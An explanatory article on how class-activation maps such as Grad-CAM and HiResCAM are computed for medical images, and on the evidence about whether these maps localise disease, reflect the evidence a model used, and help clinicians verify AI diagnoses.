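# Class-activation maps as explanations for clinicians: when viewing them helps to check an AI diagnosis

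## How a class-activation map is made and how it could expose a wrong diagnosis

A class-activation map (CAM) is a coloured overlay on a medical image. It shows how much each region contributed to an AI model's score for one diagnosis, usually with red for the largest contributions and blue for the smallest. A model for chest X-rays might give "pneumonia" a probability of 91%, and the overlay might show a red patch at the base of the right lung. CAMs are one family of saliency maps, which are overlays that mark the parts of an image that mattered to a model's output.

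Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class-activation maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, using photographs of everyday objects and scenes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) extended the technique to many more kinds of network in *Grad-CAM*. In *Unveiling the black box*, a systematic review of explanation methods for medical images, Muhammad and Bendechache (2024) count Grad-CAM among the most popular.

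Class-activation maps appeal to doctors because nobody could follow the millions of multiplications behind a model's score, whereas any doctor can see whether a red patch lies on the lung or beside it. *HiResCAM* (Draelos and Carin, 2020), which proposes a variant of Grad-CAM for CT scans, gives "rapid verification of model correctness" as a reason for wanting such explanations. But the steps that produce the map, described below, discard some of the information a doctor would need for that check.

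### From image to score

Most CAMs are made from convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern and small elsewhere, and the grid of sums is called a feature map. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later layers apply filters to the earlier feature maps and respond to larger, more complicated patterns. An algorithm determines these patterns during training by adjusting the numbers in the filters until the network's scores fit the diagnoses that came with the training images.

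The network's last convolutional layer produces hundreds of coarse feature maps (1,024 in the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted). The maps in those adapted networks were grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells, and the original version of one of the networks, GoogLeNet, had a grid of only 7 by 7. If an X-ray is 224 pixels wide and the final map is 14 cells wide, each cell corresponds to a square of roughly 16 by 16 pixels.

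In the design that Zhou and colleagues used, the network then averages the cells of each feature map to get a single number, a step called global average pooling. For each diagnosis, it multiplies these averages by that diagnosis's own set of weights and adds up the results to get the class score. A pattern resembling a bright line across a rib could therefore count heavily towards "fracture" and hardly at all towards "pneumonia". A final function converts the scores for all the diagnoses into probabilities.

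### From score to map

The network averages first and weights afterwards. The sum comes out the same if one weights first and averages afterwards, and this reversal is the whole trick behind a CAM. Multiply every cell of every feature map by that map's weight, add the weighted maps together, and stop before averaging:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), w_k^c is the weight of that feature map for diagnosis c, and M_c is the class-activation map.

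Take a network with only two feature maps of four cells each. The first is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which means that its pattern occurs strongly in the top left corner and nowhere else. The second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. Their weights for the diagnosis are 0.5 and 1. The weighted maps are then [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], and the CAM is their sum, [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. Its mean is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The network's own route gives the same answer: the two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, and 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. The mean of the map is the class score. (The example leaves out the bias, a constant that many networks add to the score whatever the image. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. They also pool by summing where Selvaraju and colleagues average, so in their notation the map adds up to the score.)

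For this design, a CAM is an exact breakdown of the score, cell by cell. Many other networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the score, so no single weight links a feature map to a diagnosis. Such a network can be rebuilt and retrained to suit the method, but this can make it less accurate. In a comparison reported by Selvaraju and colleagues, the rebuilt version of VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, misclassified about three more images in every hundred than the original.

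Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by working out the weights from gradients. The gradient at a cell is the amount by which the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map and uses the average as that map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

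Here y^c is the score for diagnosis c, A^k is feature map k, and i and j number its rows and columns. The ReLU function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

In the small example, raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises that map's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.125. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 0.125 and 0.25, and the map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]], which is the CAM divided by four. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that on networks that suit CAM, the two methods always give the same map up to a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. On other networks, the gradients can differ from cell to cell within one feature map, and averaging discards those differences. Draelos and Carin argue that this can shift the red patch onto the wrong organ. Such a shift would reduce the map's faithfulness, meaning how well it shows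 the evidence the model used.

Removing the negative values also hides evidence against the diagnosis, which a doctor who is checking it may want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues removed these values because they wanted maps that pick out one object in a photograph. Without this step, the error rate in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. The same paper shows that reversing the sign of the gradients makes Grad-CAM highlight the evidence against an answer, but this produces a second map, which the ordinary display does not include. Another option is to compute a map for each of two competing answers, as Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) did for "fracture" and "absence of fracture" on X-rays of the spine in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*.

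### Enlarging, rescaling and colouring

What remains is a grid of perhaps 14 by 14 numbers, which software must turn into a picture. It first enlarges the grid to the size of the image, typically by blending the values of neighbouring cells. The smooth contours of a heatmap come from this blending and carry no detail beyond the original grid. Next it rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1. The most common formula subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the range:

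$$F'=\frac{F-\min(F)}{\max(F)-\min(F)}$$

Finally it assigns each value a colour and lays the result over the image.

Rescaling removes important information about how much evidence there was for the class. Suppose a second patient's map is [[0.2, 0], [0, 0.2]]. The class score is 0.1, a tenth of the first patient's. After rescaling, both maps become [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and show the same two patches in full red. The colour shows only a region's share of the evidence within one image.

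Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, yet VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer" and "tiger cat" probabilities close to zero. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the animals clearly and in the right places. The researchers present this as proof that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also means that a doctor could see a clear, well-placed map for a diagnosis that the model has all but ruled out.

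The map's values before rescaling hold useful information that an ordinary display does not show. In another test, the same researchers discarded a predicted object whenever the highest value of its unscaled map fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% when judged by both this rule and the position of the peak, against 60.3% for a rival method.

Rescaling can also mislead in the other direction, by making almost the whole image appear to matter. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes maps in which one cell has an exceptionally low value. For example, the formula turns [[2, 0], [0, −8]] into [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 0]], so two cells that contributed nothing appear at 80% of full brightness. Grad-CAM largely avoids this problem because it sets negative cells to zero before rescaling.

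One repair is to add a small constant to the denominator. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) shows that a map whose whole range is smaller than the constant then never reaches half brightness, so weak maps stay dark. With a constant of 0.5, the strong map in the example would peak at 0.8 and the weak one at about 0.29. Another repair is to use one colour scale for many maps. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) compares separate and shared scales for a different kind of heatmap. Separate scales bring out the nuances within each component of the heatmap, but only a shared scale makes the heatmaps comparable in magnitude.

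The map sometimes happens to indicate how confident the model is. Pe and colleagues observed that the highlighted area in their coarser maps grew with the model's confidence. They saw no clear relation in the finer maps, which they took from an earlier layer of the same network. Printing the model's probability next to the map is a simpler way to show confidence, and it is probably mostly sufficient, provided that the reader does not still interpret a deeper red as greater confidence.

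### What the colours leave out

Even a perfectly scaled map gives only a location. The entry *Class activation mapping (CAM)* in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, explains that the heatmap shows where in the image the network is metaphorically looking, but not which details it is looking at. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the heatmap covers the cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other kind of cat. To bring out the stripes and pointed ears, they had to combine Grad-CAM with a second, sharper technique.

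The four-cell example has the same gap. Its two red cells get their values from different patterns, one strong with a small weight and the other weaker with a large weight, but the map [[2, 0], [0, 2]] doesn't distinguish them. A red patch at the base of a lung could likewise reflect the density of the tissue, the edge of the heart or a drain.

A map also doesn't explain why the pattern should count as disease. The weights reflect whatever accompanied the diagnosis in the training images, whether or not there was a good medical reason for the association. Draelos and Carin describe a well-known case in which Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and CAMs revealed that it was using metal tokens and other traces of the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so these traces predicted it rather well. Sorting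 the X-rays by hospital alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is the best example of CAMs' usefulness in medicine, but the maps only showed which parts of the image the network relied on. People who knew what a metal token was had to recognize that the network was relying on the wrong thing, and this finding about the model did not settle whether any given patient had pneumonia.

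The absence of red on a map is poor evidence that a region is normal. If a tumour activates none of the patterns that count towards the diagnosis, the map cells covering it add nothing to the score and stay blue, just as they do over healthy tissue. The same happens to a second lesion of the right kind when the first was enough for a high score. Draelos and Carin note that classifiers tend to concentrate on small, telling regions, so some maps mark ground-glass opacity (a hazy whitening of the lung on CT) on only one side of the chest when both sides have it. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps to outline whole objects in photographs, the outlines sometimes covered people's faces but not their clothes, and missed thin bicycle frames, which they attributed to the 14-by-14 grid. A grid that coarse could also miss a hairline fracture, which is even thinner.

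### Verification and its four outcomes

The relevant use of the map here is verification, which means deciding from the image, the map and one's own knowledge whether a particular AI diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define the term in nearly the same way, as determining whether a proposed answer is correct, and base their whole account of AI explanations on it. The AI may be right or wrong, and the clinician may follow or reject its diagnosis, so there are four possible outcomes.

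| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give the same definitions after reviewing 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. (Only two of the 22 involved people with relevant expertise. The others relied on lay people, which is one reason to prefer studies of practising doctors.)

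A radiologist who had already settled on pneumonia before the AI proposed it has agreed with the AI without relying on it. To separate agreement from reliance, experimenters must record the radiologist's diagnosis both before and after the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments did so. Experimenters can then count how often the advice corrected a mistaken first diagnosis, and how often people kept a correct first diagnosis when the advice was wrong.

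Fok and Weld object more fundamentally that the four-outcome scheme judges a decision by how it turned out. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure human 60% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. They would rather call reliance appropriate when clinicians follow whichever judgment is more likely to be right, the AI's or their own. This is a good objection to blaming a doctor for a single case. It has less force over a hundred cases with established answers, where counting each kind of error shows which way the map is shifting clinicians' decisions.

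They also point out that, however reliance is defined, rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not produce the right one. They imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, one person is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Even if both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, they reach only 82% and 55%, because they must rely on their own skill in the other 90% of cases. Similarly, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) could use a map flawlessly and still be less accurate than an expert using the same map.

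### A hundred invented cases

A doctor can calculate how much a strange-looking map should lower their confidence in the AI. The numbers in this example are invented, but the same arithmetic works with others. An AI diagnoses 100 patients and is right in 85 cases. Its map looks plausible to the doctor in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong.

| | Map looks plausible | Map looks implausible | All cases |
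|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| **AI is wrong** | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **All cases** | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| **Chance that the AI is right** | 88% | 74% | 85% |

Before looking at the map, the doctor should put the chance that the AI is right at 85%. A plausible map raises it to 68 in 77, or 88%, and an implausible map lowers it to 17 in 23, or 74%. Implausible maps appear with a fifth of right diagnoses and two fifths of wrong ones, but right diagnoses are so much more common that the AI is probably right even when the map looks wrong.

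A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with an implausible map would discard 17 right answers to catch 6 wrong ones. She would have to diagnose those 23 patients herself, and get more than 17 of them right to do better than the AI alone. An expert might manage that, but a resident might not, particularly if implausible maps tend to occur with difficult images. She would also accept the 9 wrong diagnoses with plausible maps, perhaps with less scrutiny than if she had seen no map.

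Taking a second look at the 23 cases is more sensible than rejecting the AI's diagnoses in all of them. Rejecting a diagnosis because of its map alone makes sense only if an implausible map makes the AI more likely to be wrong than right. With 85 right diagnoses and 15 wrong ones, implausible maps would have to be at least 5.7 times as common among the wrong diagnoses as among the right ones. In the example they are twice as common. If they were equally common in both groups, the map would not help the doctor check the diagnosis, because the chance that it was right would be 85% whatever the map looked like.

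### What a map must do to help

A map can therefore help if it differs between right and wrong diagnoses, and it helps more when the difference is larger. The most encouraging figure comes from Draelos and Carin. They inspected maps for 212 wrong predictions by a network that looks for 80 abnormalities on chest CT, and judged that 79% of the maps were enough to reveal the error, because the highlighted area lay outside the body or on an obviously wrong organ. The maps came from their own method, HiResCAM, not Grad-CAM. More seriously, their main text gives no matching count for right predictions, and without one the 79% cannot support advice to clinicians. At a rate of 79%, about 12 of the 15 wrong diagnoses in the invented hundred cases would have a misplaced map. A misplaced map would then mean a wrong diagnosis 58% of the time if 10% of the right diagnoses also had one, but only 22% of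 the time if half of them did.

In an early experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and asked which network seemed more reliable. The workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This result shows that maps can help people choose between models, but both networks had classified every image in the test correctly, so the experiment did not test whether a map can expose a wrong answer. The researchers also examined some wrong answers and found that the maps made several of them look justifiable. They presented this as a strength, and it is useful to a researcher who wants to understand a failure, but it would make the failure harder for a doctor to catch.

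Fok and Weld name the two ways in which a map can mislead. An answer may be "plausible but wrong", when the model errs for a credible reason and the map highlights the area a doctor would expect. It may also be "right for the wrong reason", which tempts a careful reader to reject a correct diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of the second. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on photographs in which most of the doctors were men and nearly all the nurses were women. Maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hair, though it still labelled some of the pictures correctly.

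An explanation can improve overall results without helping people check the AI's advice. Suppose it makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, they accept about four more right answers and about one more wrong answer in every hundred cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with written explanations rather than CAMs, found something close to this. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate decisions by between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Testing whether a map helps with checking therefore requires looking at right and wrong AI diagnoses separately, because average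 accuracy can rise even when checking does not improve.

A map can also help, however plausible it looks, by sending the reader back to evidence she can judge for herself. Fok and Weld illustrate this with an AI that claims a maze has a route to the exit. Checking the bare claim would mean solving the maze, but if the AI draws the route, a person can trace it in seconds. The drawing need not show how the AI found the route, so in their view an explanation could misrepresent how the model works and still be useful for a single decision. A heatmap over a suspected small lung nodule might work the same way. The radiologist looks at the spot, sees either a nodule or a blood vessel, and then hardly needs the heatmap.

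Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often. They list medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually describe the model's process without allowing anyone to check its answer. They tabulated 29 experimental tasks in 2023 and credit explanations with making the human and the AI together better than either alone in only five (maze solving and four sets of written questions). The two experiments in the table with heatmaps of image regions showed no such gain. However, those experiments used ordinary pictures and the models available at the time, and a radiologist knows far more about a suspicious shadow than an online worker knows about a bird they are asked to name. The table therefore seems to give reason for doubt about heatmaps in radiology, but it doesn't settle whether they help there.

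A valid route through the maze proves that the exit is reachable, but a faulty route does not prove that it is unreachable, since there may be another. In the same way, a visible break under the red patch is strong evidence for a diagnosis of "fracture", but a red patch over nothing in particular does not show that the bone is whole. When the diagnosis is "no fracture", there is no comparable feature for the map to mark. The networks of Pe and colleagues do produce a map for that diagnosis, but a highlight on healthy bone shows at most that this piece of bone looks healthy, so the reader still has to search the rest of the image to rule out a fracture.

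## Whether the maps mark the disease or the evidence the model used

A map can highlight a tumour that had no effect on the model's diagnosis, or a pacemaker lead that strongly influenced it. Researchers therefore distinguish localisation, which is how well the highlighted region overlaps the region that specialists mark as diseased, from faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects the evidence the model used. A third property, plausibility, is only how reasonable the map looks to a clinician. Localisation is the easiest of the three to measure, because radiologists can outline the disease and a computer can compare the outlines with the map.

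### The chest X-ray benchmark

In the standard comparison, from 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* describes it as the first study to compare such maps with human experts across several findings. Three of the seven (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM) were class-activation methods. Three others, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, trace the model's score back to individual pixels. The last, Occlusion, covers parts of the image and records how the score changes.

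The researchers used three convolutional networks, DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, but tried four of the seven methods only on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, so their main results are for that pair. Combining 30 trained networks into one model improved the maps, so a hospital running a single network should expect somewhat worse ones.

Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference set the human benchmark. The main measure of agreement was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that they cover together:

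$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

The overlap score compares the reference outline with the region highlighted on the map. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. If the map highlights all 100 pixels of a lesion and 300 pixels outside it, the overlap is only 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25.

The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of X-rays in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline, whatever the size and shape of the highlighted region. The radiologists in the benchmark group also marked the one point that best represented each finding, so the hit rate could be calculated for them too.

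Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hits. The model could classify a finding well and still produce a poor map. It recognised support devices almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the map's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

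Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), and for consolidation it was 128.1% higher. Overlap cannot exceed 1, so the radiologists' average for consolidation must have been below 0.44. Grad-CAM's higher overlap probably reflects how differently doctors outline a hazy area more than it reflects precision in the maps. Its hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

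These comparisons cover only X-rays in which the finding was present. The researchers chose them so that a wrong classification would not count against the map, because the radiologists knew which findings to outline and the model did not have that information. This is a fair test of localisation, but it leaves out false alarms. If a model reports a collapsed lung in a healthy patient, the map has no diseased region to match. The benchmark therefore measures how often a map misses a disease that is present, but not how often it looks misplaced when the disease is absent.

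### Small lesions, complicated shapes and confident models

The researchers and a radiologist looked through the maps to find out why they fell short. The highlighted regions were usually much larger than the radiologists' outlines and spilled over anatomical boundaries. Where a disease appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one large patch. These errors are to be expected, because software makes the maps by enlarging and smoothing a coarse grid. Such a grid can cover an enlarged heart reasonably well but cannot trace the thin rim of air around a collapsed lung.

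Regressions confirmed the pattern for size and shape. The predicted overlap was 0.566 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.256 lower for the shapes that filled a rectangle worst than for those that filled one best. Each regression considered only one feature, so they cannot separate the effects of size and shape when small lesions also have awkward outlines. The pattern is unfortunate for clinicians because small nodules are easy to overlook, while few radiologists need a heatmap to find an enlarged heart.

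Maps also overlapped the disease more when the model was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation was 0.285, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. It reached 0.690 for fluid around the lung and 0.734 for pneumothorax (air around the lung), though the pneumothorax figure comes from only 11 cases. The researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model makes a positive diagnosis with high confidence.

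This suggestion seems reasonable but goes a little beyond the evidence. The analysis of confidence included false alarms, which have an overlap of zero however sensible their maps look. If the model was less confident about its false alarms, that alone would produce some correlation between confidence and overlap. When the researchers looked only at X-rays with the disease present and used hits instead of overlap, they found a positive correlation for four of the ten findings. Eurasia Review quotes Rajpurkar's own conclusion that saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

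The gap remains in newer tests. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates for 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford. Radiologists marked a point inside the reference outline in 88.8% of cases. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside it in 57.5% of cases for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides the image into patches and exchanges information among them.

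In the same study, hit rates varied widely between hospitals and between findings. The DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% on all the annotated Stanford findings and 32.7% on those from two hospitals in Vietnam. It correctly marked an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the American centre that supplied the study's internal test images, but correctly marked thickening of the lung's lining in 5.3% of cases on the Vietnamese X-rays. An average hit rate is therefore of little use to a doctor deciding whether to take a particular map seriously.

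### A misplaced map can be truthful

Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localisation could come from the model or from the saliency method. A faithful map should miss the disease if the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but an inaccurate map can miss it even when the model relied on the disease. The two maps could look identical, and only the first would be a reason to doubt the model.

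Doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two often appear together in training images, and a network may learn to diagnose pneumothorax from the drain. A faithful map of that network would mark the drain. Its localisation of the disease would be poor, but a radiologist could see from it that the model had recognised the treatment and might miss pneumothorax in an untreated patient. If the map marked the air around the lung instead, its localisation would be excellent, but the radiologist could not see that the model had relied on the drain.

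Heatmaps sometimes highlight medical devices instead of disease. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. These were attention maps rather than CAMs, and they show how strongly the model weighted each part of the image in an internal step. The experts found 54.3% of them acceptable. In another 26.7%, the highlighted area missed the disease altogether, mostly because it lay on pacemaker leads and other devices. The model's urgency ratings also agreed poorly with radiologists' (a weighted kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model quite possibly relied on the devices, in which case the worst-graded maps were among the most informative, but grading the position of the highlighted area can't show whether it did.

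### How averaging gradients can highlight the wrong organ

In other cases the map itself is wrong. Draelos and Carin show how Grad-CAM can mark an organ that counted against the diagnosis. The final layer of their chest CT network gives every cell of a feature map its own weight, whereas the original CAM design averages each feature map before weighting it. The same pattern can therefore count differently depending on where it appears. Dense tissue, for example, might raise the score for a lung disease if it is in the lung but lower it if it is in the heart, where density is normal.

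An invented example with one four-cell feature map shows what goes wrong. The top left cell covers the lung, the top right cell covers the heart, and the other two cover nothing relevant. The feature map is [[2, 4], [0, 0]], so the pattern is present in the lung and stronger in the heart. The weights for the diagnosis are [[3, −1], [0, 0]]. The lung adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the score and the heart subtracts 4 × 1 = 4, for a total of 2.

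Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which here equal the weights, to get (3 − 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Multiplying the whole feature map by 0.5 gives [[1, 2], [0, 0]], and rescaling gives [[0.5, 1], [0, 0]]. The heart appears in full red and the lung at half strength, although all the evidence for the diagnosis came from the lung.

The error arises because a single average weight can only make a feature map stronger or weaker as a whole, or reverse all its signs at once. It cannot keep the lung positive while making the heart negative. HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

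$$H^c=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example this gives [[6, −4], [0, 0]], which adds up to the score. Once software has removed the negative value and rescaled the rest, only the lung is red. Draelos and Carin publish two similar real examples, both lung findings. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw the Grad-CAM map might well have rejected a diagnosis the model had made on sensible grounds.

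HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM's flaw doesn't affect every network either, and it probably does not explain the gap in the 2022 benchmark. In its standard form, DenseNet-121 averages each feature map before weighting it, so the gradients are the same in every cell of a map and averaging them loses no information.

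Draelos and Carin also report a 37% improvement in how well their maps stayed within the correct organ. They achieved this by combining HiResCAM with a training penalty that discouraged the network from raising an abnormality's score based on regions outside the organ where it occurs. The penalty changes what evidence the model uses, while HiResCAM changes only how the map displays that evidence. A better localisation score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model or the map has improved.

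Even when a map divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer, it may not show which part of the image the model used. Each cell draws on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers on the overlay, and in a transformer it can draw on the whole image. A cell over diseased lung may therefore carry information about a drain some distance away. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) calls this leakage and measures how much the most predictive part of the image overlaps the diseased region. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the overlap was 0.53. A two-stage strategy to reduce leakage achieved 0.76, compared with 0.58 for a single-stage baseline. Because of leakage, a red patch over the disease is weaker evidence than it appears that the model used the disease.

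### Heatmaps compared with the average patient

A map can also mark the disease because diseases tend to appear in predictable places. An enlarged heart is in the same part of the chest as a normal one, and fluid around the lung tends to collect at the bottom of the chest when the patient is upright. A patch drawn in the usual place would often be correct even if it were drawn without looking at the patient's X-ray.

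In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested how much of the apparent success of heatmaps comes from this. They examined four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5), which take an image and text and produce text such as an answer or a report. The heatmaps were attention maps, so the results do not carry over directly to CAMs. According to The New Indian Express, Parameswari Krishnamurthy led the study, and the medical image computing conference MICCAI 2026 accepted it.

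The team compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings in three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax. They also compared the heatmaps with simple anatomical templates built from averaged data. A template marks where a finding usually lies, so it sets a minimum standard. If a heatmap matches the radiologists' markings no better than a template does, there is no evidence that it uses information from the individual X-ray.

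The Russian-language article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) reports that none of the four models did better than the templates on typical cases. On atypical cases, in which the disease lay far from its average position, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma marked places specific to the patient's image, but the two LLaVA models did not. This is encouraging for the first two models, because templates fail when the disease is in an unusual position. But since templates do at least as well on typical cases, which doctors see most often, a well-placed heatmap on such a case is poor evidence that the model has located the disease.

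Other work supports the comparison with templates. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found that GPT-4 located findings well when their anatomical position was fixed and poorly when it varied, though they tested locations given in the model's answers, not heatmaps. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes a related check that moves a model's predicted box without changing its size or shape. It also shows that the choice of cut-off, or the rule for turning a heatmap into a box, can alter a localisation score by more than the reported advantage of a new method. Small differences between published scores therefore deserve little weight.

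The Hyderabad team also found that the heatmaps became less accurate when it removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If he is right, a model that wrongly diagnosed fluid around the lung would tend to highlight the place where such fluid collects. The map would look plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong, so a doctor could not use it as an independent check.

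In the audit's reader study, two radiologists judged heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2 scored highest on automatic overlap, but the radiologists rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may want to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends, so a broad patch could be more useful than a tight one. This explanation is sensible, but two readers are too few to establish it. A preference for broader maps also doesn't show that the radiologists would have diagnosed more accurately with them.

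*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) gives reason to treat heatmaps from vision-language models more cautiously than those from ordinary classifiers. On 637 cases, only 3.7% of a MedGemma model's attention fell inside the box around the finding. Boxes the researchers had moved elsewhere contained slightly more, between 4.2% and 5.2%. The researchers then tested several other heatmap methods against the public outlines from the 2022 benchmark, and none put more than 22% of the highlighting inside the radiologists' outline. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did clearly better than a shuffled baseline on every measure, so the images and scoring alone don't explain the poor results.

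### Covering the disease to see whether the answer changes

Position alone cannot establish what a model used. A more direct test is to hide the disease and repeat the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around a finding. The researchers asked each model whether the finding was present, blacked out the box, asked again, and counted how many correct answers changed. For comparison, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

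| Model | Correct answers that changed with the marked region covered | Correct answers that changed with an equal region covered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| **RAD-DINO (images only)** | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| **LLaVA-Med-7B** | 0% | 0% |

The first four models depended on the marked region to some extent, because covering it changed more answers than covering another area. But between 66.5% and 93.7% of their correct answers stayed the same when that region was covered. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question whatever the image showed, so it was right whenever the finding was present. A heatmap for one of those answers would not have shown how the model reached it, even if it marked the finding accurately.

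An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the disease. Some patients had the same finding in two or more boxes, and the researchers covered only one at a time. Among cases with a single box, the figure rose to 37.6% for Gemma but fell to 13.3% for Qwen. A disease may also leave signs outside its box, so a model could use the marked region when it is visible and still reach the same answer from those other signs when it is covered.

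RAD-DINO was the most accurate of these systems on the questions that required the image, and it changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label. It clearly used the image, but its answers rarely depended on the part that the radiologist had marked. This fits the finding that the most predictive part of the image for RAD-DINO often lay outside the diseased region. A heatmap confined to the disease would be misleading about the evidence such a model used.

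How often correct answers depended on the marked region also varied with the disease. Covering the region changed 69.7% of MedGemma's correct answers about oedema (fluid in the lungs) but at most 4% of the correct answers about lung opacity from any model that used the image. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that did not, so the 2022 benchmark's advice to put more trust in maps of confident diagnoses may not apply to vision-language models.

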